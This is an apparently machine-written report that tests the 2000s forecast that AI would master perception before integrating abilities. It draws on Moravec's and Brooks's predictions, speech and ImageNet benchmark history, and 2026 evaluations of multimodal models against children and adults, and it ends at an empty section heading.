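# Did perception prove easier than integration? A 2000s expectation about AI tested against what happened

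## What is being tested, and what counts as an ability arriving

Around 2000, many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics shared a rough expectation that machines would get working eyes, ears and limbs first. Separate programs for separate abilities would then improve one by one, and the last and hardest step would be to combine them into a single general mind. The roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks were among those who published forecasts on the subject. We can now ask whether machine senses and movement did come first, and whether integration, the combining of abilities, came last. The answer depends on what "integration" means and on how well a machine has to do something before it counts as able to do it.

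### AI research around 2000

AI at that time was more a group of related fields than a single one. Researchers specialised in vision (interpreting camera images), speech recognition (turning talk into text), planning (finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal), written language or robots. Sloman (2006) writes in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again* that AI had been splitting since the 1970s. Problems kept revealing deeper problems, and researchers could hardly keep up with their own area, so they formed communities with their own methods, conferences and journals. Success also split the field. Chuck Thorpe, of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, told Janega (2000), who was reporting on that year's main American AI conference, that as soon as researchers understand something "it's spun off and becomes its own field".

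Individual fields also had their own contests. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) recounts how DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded a series of increasingly difficult speech tasks: a small vocabulary with a fixed grammar, then newspaper text read aloud, then broadcast news, then telephone conversations. The International Planning Competition began in 1998 and gave planning a common notation for describing problems. Fifteen competitors entered in 2000, and *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition* (Bacchus, 2001) described planners that were orders of magnitude faster than those of two years before. Such contests measured progress within a field very well, but they did not test whether a planner could act on what a vision program saw, because the planner received its problem already written in the notation. RoboCup,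 the robot football tournament that began in 1997, was a partial exception, since a player has to find the ball as well as kick it.

Software was divided along the same boundaries, usually into modules, each a separately built program for one ability. The usual plan for a more capable machine was to connect several modules. Ron Brachman, then a research vice president at AT&T Labs, described to Janega a telephone help line in which a speech recogniser would pass the caller's words to an expert system, a program that reasons through a stored list of likelihoods. If the recogniser writes "can" where the caller said "can't", the expert system receives a well-formed but wrong sentence and has no audio to check it against.

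By the middle of the decade, several senior researchers were worried about integration. Bobrow (2005), in *AAAI*, said the most important challenge facing AI was getting modules built by different methods to interact in larger systems. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, thought the field now had a comprehensive toolbox, so that architecture and integration "emerge as central". Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, argued that components that are not intelligent in isolation produce intelligence by working together, and that a field that studied only the components could miss its own goal. Sloman was not sure the fragments would fit together at all. All four were urging colleagues to work on integration, so their remarks are at least as much evidence that it was neglected as that it was difficult.

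### What deep learning changed

Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data instead of writing rules by hand for what counts as an edge, a vowel or a face. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the numbers to bring the next output slightly closer.

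Neural networks were an old idea that had long been unfashionable. Mackworth listed them among the "pretenders" that AI researchers had attacked and excluded early on. They had lacked enough data and computers fast enough to use it. In 2012 a deep network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers in other fields soon switched methods.

Speech recognition is a useful example of the switch, partly because "learning replaced rules" oversimplifies what happened there. Speech researchers had been fitting statistical models to data since the 1970s. *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (Baker, Deng and colleagues, 2009) noted that one family of these models still predominated more than thirty years later, using sound features that people had designed. Deep networks took over more and more of that pipeline. On a standard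 set of telephone conversations, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported that the share of wrong words had fallen from 14% "just a few years ago" to 5.5% with the paper's own new system.

The other change, which bears directly on integration, is that vision and speech began to use some of the same network designs, after decades in which researchers in the two fields had gone to separate conferences. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft built part of their speech recogniser from VGG and ResNet, two designs that other researchers had made for recognising images. Their system still combined the outputs of many networks, but with designs now shared between the fields, training one network on both vision and speech became realistic to try.

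### Senses, movement and the meanings of integration

Perception is turning raw input from cameras, microphones or touch sensors into knowledge of what is there. A person who glances at a kitchen counter and knows that the glass behind the kettle is half full and too near the edge is perceiving. Recognition is the part of perception that names an object, a word or a face, such as identifying the glass as a glass. A program can be very good at naming glasses without indicating that one is about to fall.

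Motor control is moving a body. It divides into locomotion, such as climbing stairs, and manipulation, which is grasping and handling things, such as buttoning a shirt. Unlike the stairs, the shirt changes shape every time the fingers touch it.

"Integration" is an umbrella word, and it covers at least three things.

- Joining is making separate abilities work together in one system. Somebody says "pass me the blue mug", and the listener has to understand the words, find the right mug and pick it up.
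- Generality is one system doing many tasks for which nobody specially built it. An office temp translates a letter in the morning and repairs a spreadsheet after lunch.
- Long unaided work is carrying a task of many steps to its end without human help. Organising a house move takes weeks of it, including finding another van when the first firm cancels.

A machine can join several abilities, be general, or complete a long series of steps alone without having the other two properties. Cerebus, a robot that a Northwestern University team brought to the 2000 conference, could answer basic questions, avoid people in a crowded hallway and follow someone on request. It joined several abilities but had very little generality. A program that only reads and writes text may be quite general but has no senses to join. The software that lands a spacecraft completes a long series of steps alone but can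 do nothing else.

Writers of the period switched between these meanings. Bobrow clearly meant joining. Laird and van Lent (2000) meant something closer to generality when they wrote, in *Human-Level AI's Killer Application*, of systems with all the capabilities of humans. A later research plan, the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, uses the single heading "Integration" for both the aim of much broader capabilities and the method of composing independently developed ones. The difference matters a great deal if generality can be reached some other way, but anyone who thinks the method is the only way to the aim will hardly notice it.

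### Three thresholds, and the case of speech

This report uses three thresholds for the arrival of an ability. An ability reaches demonstration when someone has shown it once in a laboratory, parity when a machine equals ordinary people on a test, and dependable use when the machine works reliably in ordinary surroundings at a useful cost. In 2000, Brachman's help line had passed only the demonstration threshold. "It's working in the labs," he told Janega, and "in a sense this close".

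Speech transcription shows how far the date can move. The usual measure is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S counts wrong words, D missing words, I added words, and N the words in the correct transcript. (Because of the added words, the rate can exceed 100%.)

Even the demonstration date is open to argument. A Bell Labs machine recognised spoken digits from a single speaker in 1952. In 1992 a Carnegie Mellon system called Sphinx-II handled continuous speech with a large vocabulary from speakers it had not trained on. Shops were selling dictation software for home computers by 1997. Yet in 2009 Baker and colleagues judged speech recognition "far from being a solved problem", because accuracy dropped badly when the audio differed, sometimes only slightly, from the training conditions.

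The parity claim came in 2016. To measure human performance, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft added a standard test set to the weekly workload of professional transcribers without telling them. Half the test, Switchboard, is calls between strangers on a set topic, and the other half, CallHome, is calls between friends and family. Microsoft's system did very slightly better than the professionals on both. Saon and colleagues at IBM then repeated the human part of the experiment more carefully, with three transcribers and a senior colleague who checked their work. The best of the three did much better than Microsoft's transcribers.

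| Word error rate, % | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, Xiong and colleagues | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Switchboard, Saon and colleagues | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| CallHome, Xiong and colleagues | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CallHome, Saon and colleagues | 6.8 | 10.3 |

By IBM's figures, parity was near for Switchboard but a "distant dream" for CallHome. Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings, which favours any system that is good at memorising voices. So the date of parity depends on how hard the human transcribers were trying. It also depends on the reference transcript, which for conversation is itself the work of human transcribers, a point that *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) makes about the whole debate. The question stayed open after 2017. On American religious radio, which is mostly clear and planned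 speech, *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) gives 5.14% for one automatic pipeline, not necessarily the best of its year, against 2.57% between two human transcribers.

Dependable use comes later still, and unevenly. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven widely used systems on real speech that human listeners transcribed with an average error of 4.7%. The systems made almost no errors with older English speakers, but the best one got 18.2% of English-speaking children's words wrong. On English utterances of fewer than six words, like those people say to a voice assistant, error rates ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%.

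Distance from the microphone has a similar effect. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) found that the average error of fifteen leading systems rose from 4.4% close to the microphone to 41.3% across a noisy room, with the same speakers reading the same kind of sentences. The rooms were simulated, though the simulation matched recordings from a real office to within about 1.7 points on average, and the test excluded closed commercial systems. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) did test commercial products, eleven systems in all, in October and November 2026. Two of them had nearly equal error rates on quiet English dictation, 7.4% and 7.3%, but when the speaker whispered, one rose to 34.7% and the other only to 8.8%. Most of the English results come from a single speaker, but the gap held up on recordings of 107 others. Four systems lost between 7% and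 31% of whispered words and six lost under 2%, so the technology can handle whispering, though some products don't.

The main advantage of automatic transcription is that it saves labour. According to *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for researchers who interview pupils during lessons, a professional transcriber needs 25 minutes for 5 minutes of audio. But the manual also says that automatic transcripts from noisy classrooms are likely to need significant correction, which reduces the saving.

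Suppose someone in 2000 had forecast that computers would transcribe ordinary speech by 2020. If the test is demonstration, the forecast was out of date when it was made. If the test is parity, it is right or slightly wrong, depending on whether Microsoft's transcribers or IBM's set the human standard. For dependable use, it is right for an adult dictating in a quiet room and still wrong, at the end of 2026, for a child talking across a kitchen. The thresholds need not be met in order. People were buying dictation software nearly two decades before anyone claimed parity on conversation.

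### Coming first and being easy

People often confuse the claim that perception would come first, which is about dates, with the claim that perception is easy, which is about effort. A phrase like "perception proved easier" makes this confusion more likely.

Moravec's best-known sentence on the subject is about how difficult abilities are to build, not the order in which they arrive. *Is Moravec's paradox still relevant for AI today*, a blog post by the chip company Graphcore, quotes him as saying it is "comparatively easy" to get adult-level play at checkers out of a computer and "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Someone could agree and still expect machine sight to arrive before a general machine mind, because a hard problem can be solved early if enough people work on it or if everything else depends on it.

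Baker and colleagues credit decades of DARPA programmes, shared recordings and common evaluations for much of the progress in speech recognition, and by 2017 Saon and colleagues could train on nearly 2,000 hours of transcribed conversation. The early arrival of speech recognition is therefore weak evidence that it was easy. Generality had almost no comparable support. Laird and van Lent wrote in 2000 that human-level AI was one of the field's fundamental goals, but that there was "little active research directly pursuing this goal". The late arrival of an ability that few people were trying to build could mean that it was hard, or only that work on it started late.

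## Who expected senses and movement first, and who disagreed

Hans Moravec, who had worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute since 1980, thought that perception and movement were the hardest abilities to give a machine, but also that robots would get them first. These beliefs are more compatible than they seem. His version of the expectation is the easiest to test because he put dates on his forecast and repeated it for nearly two decades. Brooks, Brachman and Bobrow gave no such dates, and other researchers of the time expected a different order or doubted that separate abilities could be joined at all.

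### Moravec's timetable

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) forecast four generations of general-purpose robot. Each would take about a decade and have roughly the mental powers of some kind of animal.

| Generation | Dates | Comparable animal | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | Reptile | Gets around, finds and handles most objects, follows fixed programs |
| Second | 2010–2020 | Small mammal | Learns from success and failure |
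| Third | 2020–2030 | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of its surroundings |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | Human | Reasons |

He illustrated the steps with a robot that cooks beef Stroganoff. The first-generation robot follows a fixed list of instructions. If it bangs its elbow on a cupboard while chopping, it keeps doing so until the owner moves it or the manufacturer changes the program. A second-generation program has alternatives for each cooking step, such as chopping with the left hand instead of the right, and gives each a numerical weight for how desirable it is. A collision lowers the weights of whatever the robot has just done, and a well-finished task raises them, so the robot gradually switches hands. The third-generation robot has these collisions in a simulated kitchen before it works in the real one.

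The fourth generation depends on that simulation. The reasoning programs of 1991 worked from small amounts of clean information that people had prepared, and they could not use the large amounts of noisy data from a camera. But a good simulator would contain tidy facts, such as that a knife is on the countertop. Moravec thought a robot with such a simulator could be "married to a reasoning program" and would then have most human abilities.

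Moravec expected first-generation robots to have only reptile-level senses, but to climb stairs, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He expected human-level perception and movement only in the fourth generation. He therefore forecast that crude senses would come first and improve for thirty years, with reasoning added at the end.

Moravec's near-term forecasts kept slipping. In 1978 he argued that a crash programme might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years. By 1988 he expected it in forty years, on a ten-thousand-dollar personal computer. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, again said forty years, this time on a thousand-dollar machine. He admitted one big failure in his earlier short-term predictions, the missing household robot, and then promised small home vacuum robots by 2005 and multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010.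 Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, kept 2010 for the universal robot, now with a "lizardlike" mind. Mouselike, monkeylike and humanlike generations would follow, the last made by "melding" reasoning programs with third-generation robots. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he was still forecasting lizard-level robots by 2010 and human-level ones by 2040. By then his own company had sold its first dozen warehouse robots.

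Moravec doubted the even spacing of his schedule, which came from matching animal brains to steadily rising computer power. In the 1998 preface he wrote that evolution took 300 million years to get from tiny insect-brained ancestors to something like a lizard, 150 million more to reach a mouse, another 70 million to reach a monkey and a final 50 million to reach a human. If the forty years from 1998 were divided in the same proportions, lizard-level machines would arrive in about 2019, and mouse, monkey and human levels would all follow within the next nineteen years. Moravec did not make this calculation, but he did say that his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

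### Why the hardest part came first

Moravec drew his contrast between playing checkers and seeing like a one-year-old in his 1988 book, and people now call it Moravec's paradox. In 1991 he wrote more generally that reasoning is, in an absolute sense, "much easier than perceiving and acting". He gave the example of two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon that could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, while the best robot for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable. He estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow kinds of reasoning, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

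His explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain are very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and we do it badly, but we had nothing to compare ourselves with until computers existed. The paradox was older than his book. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) reported that early robot programs could locate and grab a block only sometimes and "with luck", even though they ran on more powerful computers than the ones that had solved calculus problems. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had described the idea in 1983 and called it a myth of the field.

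Sensing and movement were the hardest part of building an intelligent robot, but they could come first mostly because the easier part, reasoning, already existed in programs. Moravec expected the conventional AI industry to keep improving these programs while robot builders worked on the senses. Once the programs were "quite superhuman", robots would adopt them. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) compared this meeting of the two efforts to the golden spike, the ceremonial last spike that joined the American transcontinental railway in 1869. One crew was building upwards from sensing and moving, while the other was building downwards from logic and had a long head start.

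Moravec also thought the order could not easily be reversed. In *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay from around 2000, he compared conscious reasoning to ripples on a deep pool of unconscious perception and skill. He likened robot programs to muddy puddles that would deepen with continued work, but he doubted that anyone could fill a pool from the surface down, starting with reasoning. He therefore expected reasoning programs to keep lacking comprehensive verbal common sense, however useful they became.

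His timetable puts reasoning last only for robots, so a machine that proves hard theorems before any robot can do the laundry fits his expectations quite well. A machine that picked up everyday common sense from text alone would count against them much more.

Although Moravec put integrating the two routes last, he did not think it would be especially difficult. In every version he describes this step in only a sentence or two, as a marriage, a melding or a spike. He expected the heavy work to be in the simulators, which he thought would need thousands of programmers.

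### Brooks's four goals

Rodney Brooks, who headed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), agreed with Moravec about where machines were weakest. Spinney, in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, an article from about 2005, reported his ambitions as the object recognition of a toddler and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. Robots had become good at navigation, Brooks told her, but none of them manipulated their surroundings or really understood the objects they met outside the laboratory. By the time of Brooks (2008), in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, the list had grown to four:

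- The object recognition of a two-year-old, who can see that something is a shoe without ever having seen a football boot.
- The language of a four-year-old, who copes with strange accents, noise and half-finished sentences.
- The dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces, pick a playing card up off a table and find things by feel in a bag.
- The social understanding of an eight-year-old. If a girl watches her mother put chocolate in a drawer, and her brother takes it after the mother leaves, the girl knows that her mother still thinks it is there.

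The ages in the list are those at which children have these abilities. Brooks did not say that machines would acquire them in that order or by any date. He presented the four abilities, two of which are neither senses nor movement, as things that any true artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) would need, because evolution might have built higher intelligence on them.

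In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018), Brooks restated the goals but called them "pseudo goals". He refused to turn them into tests because a system can do well on a test without having the general ability that the test is supposed to indicate. Instead, he wanted people to judge the machine's competence after long acquaintance with both it and children of the right age. To illustrate a two-year-old's competence, he described holding up one of his keys in front of an audience and asking a small girl what it was. She had never seen that key, but she recognized it and answered with some scorn.

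In the same essay, Brooks also called for integration rather than leaving it for later. He wanted built-in modules that can be combined, and an architecture that gives a machine an ongoing existence of its own. He recalled someone's remark that when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Lee had a cup of coffee to support him and AlphaGo had 200 engineers. He thought that even a machine with all four abilities would be only a small part of the way to human-level intelligence. His essay is good evidence that serious people thought a general mind required perception, but it does little to support any forecast about the order in which abilities would arrive.

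### Integration as the main problem

Other researchers saw putting the parts together as the central problem, whether or not sight came before reasoning. Brachman warned that a field split into specialties could miss its goal. He called for work on systems integration and architecture (the overall plan for how parts connect) and for grand challenges to bring the specialties back together. Bobrow also argued for integration, but with the more practical aim of robust applications.

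British researchers came closer to an actual design. In the early 2000s the country's computing research community drew up a set of grand challenges, and Aaron Sloman moderated one called Architecture of Brain and Mind. It aimed to build a working robot with many of a young child's abilities. A child of three or four can already see, grab, talk and want things, and the proposal was to study how all of these fit together in one system. Under this plan, researchers would not finish the senses before starting on integration.

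Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", had a theory of why integration should be hard, which he called cognitive synergy. In his account, a mind has several kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and events, each with its own way of learning. Any of these learning processes will often get stuck and need help from the others. For example, a logical search with a million possible next steps might use a memory of a similar case to pick the few worth trying. The processes therefore have to exchange partial results all the time, which is much more demanding than passing finished words from a speech recogniser to an expert system.

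In 2011 Goertzel and Jared Wigmore concluded that if the parts of a system depend on each other so closely, a system with most of the parts will show far less than most of the intelligence, and tests along the way will make it look worse than it is. This is probably the best argument anyone gave for expecting integration to come last and suddenly. It also suits researchers whose systems do not work yet, because a nearly complete design and a mistaken one would both produce poor results. The theory is therefore hard to refute until somebody either finishes such a system or achieves general intelligence without one.

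### The dissenters

An older school of AI expected reasoning to come before senses and movement. According to Moravec, John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, held in the 1970s that existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec was skeptical, because he was at the same laboratory writing a thesis about a robot that could see, and his computer took hours to match each pair of images. SRI's robot Shakey, from about 1970, was an example of reasoning-first research. According to Moravec, who was hardly a neutral observer, its builders cared about planning and left vision and control mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates, and Shakey needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. Doug Lenat's Cyc project was an extreme case of the approach, with no eyes or hands involved. Its staff had been writing everyday knowledge as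 logical statements since the 1980s and expected to need more than a hundred million of them.

Moravec had argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster computers, and his examples included chess, image analysis and speech recognition. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) replied that many AI researchers had avoided exactly those fields because computing power so obviously limited them. They had chosen problems where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew, and faster hardware gives no particular reason to expect progress on those. Moravec answered that the reasoning school had made a "giant mistake" by working only with the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needed terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast computers. This concedes much of Hanson's point, since that knowledge has to be gathered somehow.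 When Hanson pressed him, Moravec said that computing power set the pace for the time being and that bigger systems would later need much more data gathering.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist then at Princeton, rejected the common expectation that top-down work on symbols would meet bottom-up work on the senses somewhere in the middle. He called it "hopelessly modular". He argued that the symbols in a reasoning program get their meaning from the people who read them. Connecting the program to a camera would not solve this, because somebody would still have to explain how the machine picks out the things its symbols refer to, and that is most of the problem of cognition. He thought the only workable route was from the senses upwards. A system would learn from experience to pick out horses and stripes, attach names to both, and then combine the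 names to build "zebra".

Harnad agreed with Moravec that senses and movement would come first, and held this view more strictly. But he denied that there would be a finished reasoning program to connect them to. Moravec also saw the difficulty. In 2000 he wrote that the symbols in existing programs were meaningless unless humans interpreted them, and gave the example of a medical program that needs a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. He proposed a simulator that would translate in both directions between symbols and the physical world. They disagreed about whether a translator can connect two systems that were developed separately, or whether the symbols have to develop from the senses from the beginning. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the link between names and sensory patterns. If he was right, integration happens throughout a machine's development,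 and it makes little sense to forecast it as a last step.

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane agreed with Moravec that perception was hard for computers, but they concluded that it would come late, while he saw the difficulty as a reason to start there. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they predicted which jobs computers would take by asking whether a programmer could write down rules for the work. Approving a mortgage application mostly follows rules. But a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to process a stream of sights and sounds, and nobody can say exactly what rules the driver uses. So they expected driving and similar work to stay with people.

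Demonstrations soon undermined the driving example. Scientific American lists an experimental vehicle that had already steered itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States in 1995, several driverless cars that finished a 132-mile desert course in October 2005, and several that drove for half a day in urban traffic in 2007. Levy and Murnane's assumption that programmers would have to state the rules was weak, since a program can also learn from examples. But they were writing about jobs, and none of these demonstrations put a truck driver out of work. Their forecast held up much longer when judged by dependable use.

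### How common the expectation was

Nobody seems to have polled AI researchers on this question in 2000, so any estimate of their views has to rest on remarks by people with a stake in the answer. Moravec's remarks are the most useful because he had good reason to exaggerate his support but described it as small. He called the perception route "currently an underdog" in *Ripples and Puddles*, and in 2000 he counted only a few dozen small research groups working on the robot navigation he considered fundamental. In 1998 he had complained that McCarthy's belief that modest computers would be enough for AI was "still held by many". So a forecast with dates that put lizard-like robots first was a minority view, even though it came from a famous researcher.

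The looser hope that separately built programs would one day combine into a general mind was much more common. Harnad would not have attacked it if few people had held it, and Brachman and Bobrow assumed that such a mind would be built from components. But Laird and van Lent noticed at the time that hardly anyone was acting on this hope.

None of these writers held the whole expectation, that the senses would come first and integration would be both last and hardest. Moravec expected that order, but not that integration would be the hardest part. Goertzel did think integration was hardest, but his theory doesn't require finished senses before the rest of the mind. The full expectation looks like a combination people could easily have made from the two camps' views.

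The nearest thing to a count is a 2009 survey of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, which Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published in 2011 as *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* A majority favoured an integrative approach over one built around a single technique, as one would expect at a conference where Ben Goertzel was a leading figure. The survey's four milestones were passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that judges cannot tell from a person's), managing the third grade of primary school, doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing humans altogether, so seeing and moving were not included. The respondents disagreed strongly about when the milestones would arrive and in what order.

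## Seeing and hearing: recognition came early, general vision did not

Moravec expected robots to find and handle most household objects by 2010, but that year the best programs still could not reliably name the main object in a photograph. By 2015 they could do so about as well as a practised person. The improvement came from training neural networks on examples, and this method also explains some of what the networks did not learn.

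### How a network learns to name what is in a picture

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, so a small picture 224 pixels on a side contains about 150,000 numbers. The first layer of the network passes filters over this grid. A filter is a small square of weights, say three by three. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. If the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, the sum is 0 over a blank wall where every pixel is 100, and 540 over the edge of a dark door where the pixels are 20 on the left and 200 on the right. The filter therefore produces a map of the places where the picture changes from dark to light.

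A layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and the next layer passes filters of its own over the resulting maps. Deeper layers can respond to corners, then to textures, then to things like wheels and eyes. The last layer produces one score, s, for each possible label, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(leopard) = exp(s for leopard) / sum of exp(s) over all labels

The weights start random, so the first probabilities are useless. During training, the program feeds in a photograph that somebody has labelled "leopard" and calculates the error as −log p(leopard). The error is 2.3 if the network gave "leopard" a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gave 90%. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate, for each weight, how much a slight increase would change the error. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and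 goes on to the next photographs. After many passes through the collection, the first layer has developed filters for edges and colours that nobody programmed.

The network keeps only the distinctions that lower the error. If no label depends on how many leopards there are, or which one is behind the tree, nothing in training pushes the weights to record it.

### The ImageNet contest

The contest that made this method famous ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Its organisers gave each team about 1.2 million internet photographs, which online workers had sorted into 1,000 categories, and then tested the programs on new photographs. Because a picture labelled "desk" may also contain a lamp and a cat, a program could offer five labels for each picture. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of the five matched the picture's label.

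The winner's top-5 error was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with about 60 million weights, trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error was about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up, whose program relied on hand-designed visual features. Other teams switched to deep networks almost at once, and the winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015.

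The usual figure for human error on ImageNet is about 5%, and networks got below it early in 2015. The figure comes mostly from Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, who practised on several hundred pictures, then labelled 1,500 test photographs and got 5.1% wrong. A second volunteer with less practice got 12% wrong on a smaller sample. The categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which a network trained on a million labelled examples is much better prepared to tell apart than most people are. Networks did match people on ImageNet in 2015, but the task is a rather odd one.

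The main test also left out most of what people do with their eyes. A program only had to name what was in a picture, not say how many leopards there were, what they were doing or whether the branch would hold them. A separate part of the contest covered locating objects. Programs were unreliable even at naming. In 2019 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, such as a chair lying on its side. Programs that did well on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet. A two-year-old has no trouble recognizing a chair on its side, and Brooks had set a two-year-old's competence as his first goal.

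### Recorded telephone calls

Speech recognisers came to learn in much the same way. The software cuts a recording into overlapping slices of about a fortieth of a second, measures the energy at each frequency, and lays the slices side by side to form an image, with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Networks designed for photographs therefore worked on speech too. One network scores which speech sounds each slice could belong to, and a second, trained on text, gives higher scores to sequences of words that people use.

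On the Switchboard calls, IBM's careful test had left machines slightly behind the best human transcriber, whose error rate was 5.1%. Microsoft's researchers matched that figure in August 2017, though only on calls between strangers. Like top-5 error, word error rate measures only part of perception. It counts every word equally, so missing a "not" adds no more to the error rate than missing an "um", and a program can transcribe a call perfectly without detecting that the caller is joking or that a smoke alarm is going off behind her.

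### Easy questions and expert examinations

Since about 2023, computer vision for most people has meant a language model that also accepts images, which it receives as a sequence of tokens alongside the question. Vision in this wider sense means answering any ordinary question about what is in view. By some measures these models are excellent at it. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 92.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions with pictures, covering 30 subjects. But MMMU is a weaker test of sight than it seems, because models in earlier research, also cited in *BabyVision*, got 42.9% without the pictures.

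Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) took the opposite approach to testing in *Humanity's First Exam*, which measures how often the best models get very easy things wrong. They started with failures posted on social media and sorted a pilot set of 500 prompts into 23 basic skills. Then they wrote new questions and kept only those that were easy to explain, easy for a person to solve and startling for a strong model to miss. At least one of five models from spring 2026 also had to get each question wrong at least once in four attempts. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows several coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them (four). Another shows a neon sign, and the task is to list the colour of the third letter of each word.

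Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With four tries they reached 100% on the family measure, so they were able to solve the questions. But the same five averaged only 86% when they had to solve all the variants in a family repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter test, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Smaller and older models fell much further, in one case to 18.6%.

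Part of the drop under strict scoring is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Still, the strict score better reflects what matters to anyone who wants the model to work unsupervised.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting. Image questions make up 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, so they would have produced more than half of the errors even if they were no harder than text questions. The more telling result is that extra reasoning before answering helped far less with visual errors than with text and symbols, as a model that has misread a picture can reason at length from the mistake.

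Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that some model had failed, so their exam can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026) partly avoids this problem. It argues that a test of human-level sight should establish what people can do without regard to how models perform. Its 2,876 short-answer questions, collected on that principle, range from reading text to tracking objects, and current models still showed consistent weaknesses on them.

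### Models against three-year-olds

Chen and colleagues made the comparison with children directly. They took basic visual skills from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, and collected similar images online. Two reviewers then checked that the answer to each question followed from the picture and not from knowledge or reading. The 388 questions that remained cover 22 kinds of task, including following one line through a tangle, finding two identical shapes, mentally folding paper, and counting the blocks in a pile when some are hidden.

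Chen and colleagues tested AI models in January 2026 and compared them with sixteen adults with university degrees. The adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On counting stacked blocks, no model scored above 20.5%, while the adults made no mistakes.

The children took a shorter version with 20 questions during one 45-minute class period. There were 20 children in each of four age groups, all from the same school. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives average scores, read from a chart, of about 40% for three-year-olds, 65% for six-year-olds and 88% for twelve-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45% and GPT-5.2 about 20%. Most models scored below the three-year-olds, but the three-year-olds missed more than half of the questions, so the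 paper's remark that they solve such tasks "effortlessly" is too strong. With 20 questions and children from one school, matching a model's score to an age is only a rough guide.

The newest scores are from November. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResVision*, tested four Chinese models on the full set, but not the latest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The best of the four, Kimi K3, scored 55%. Zhan and colleagues then raised its score to 81%, without retraining it, by changing how it received the pictures.

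### Where the picture gets lost

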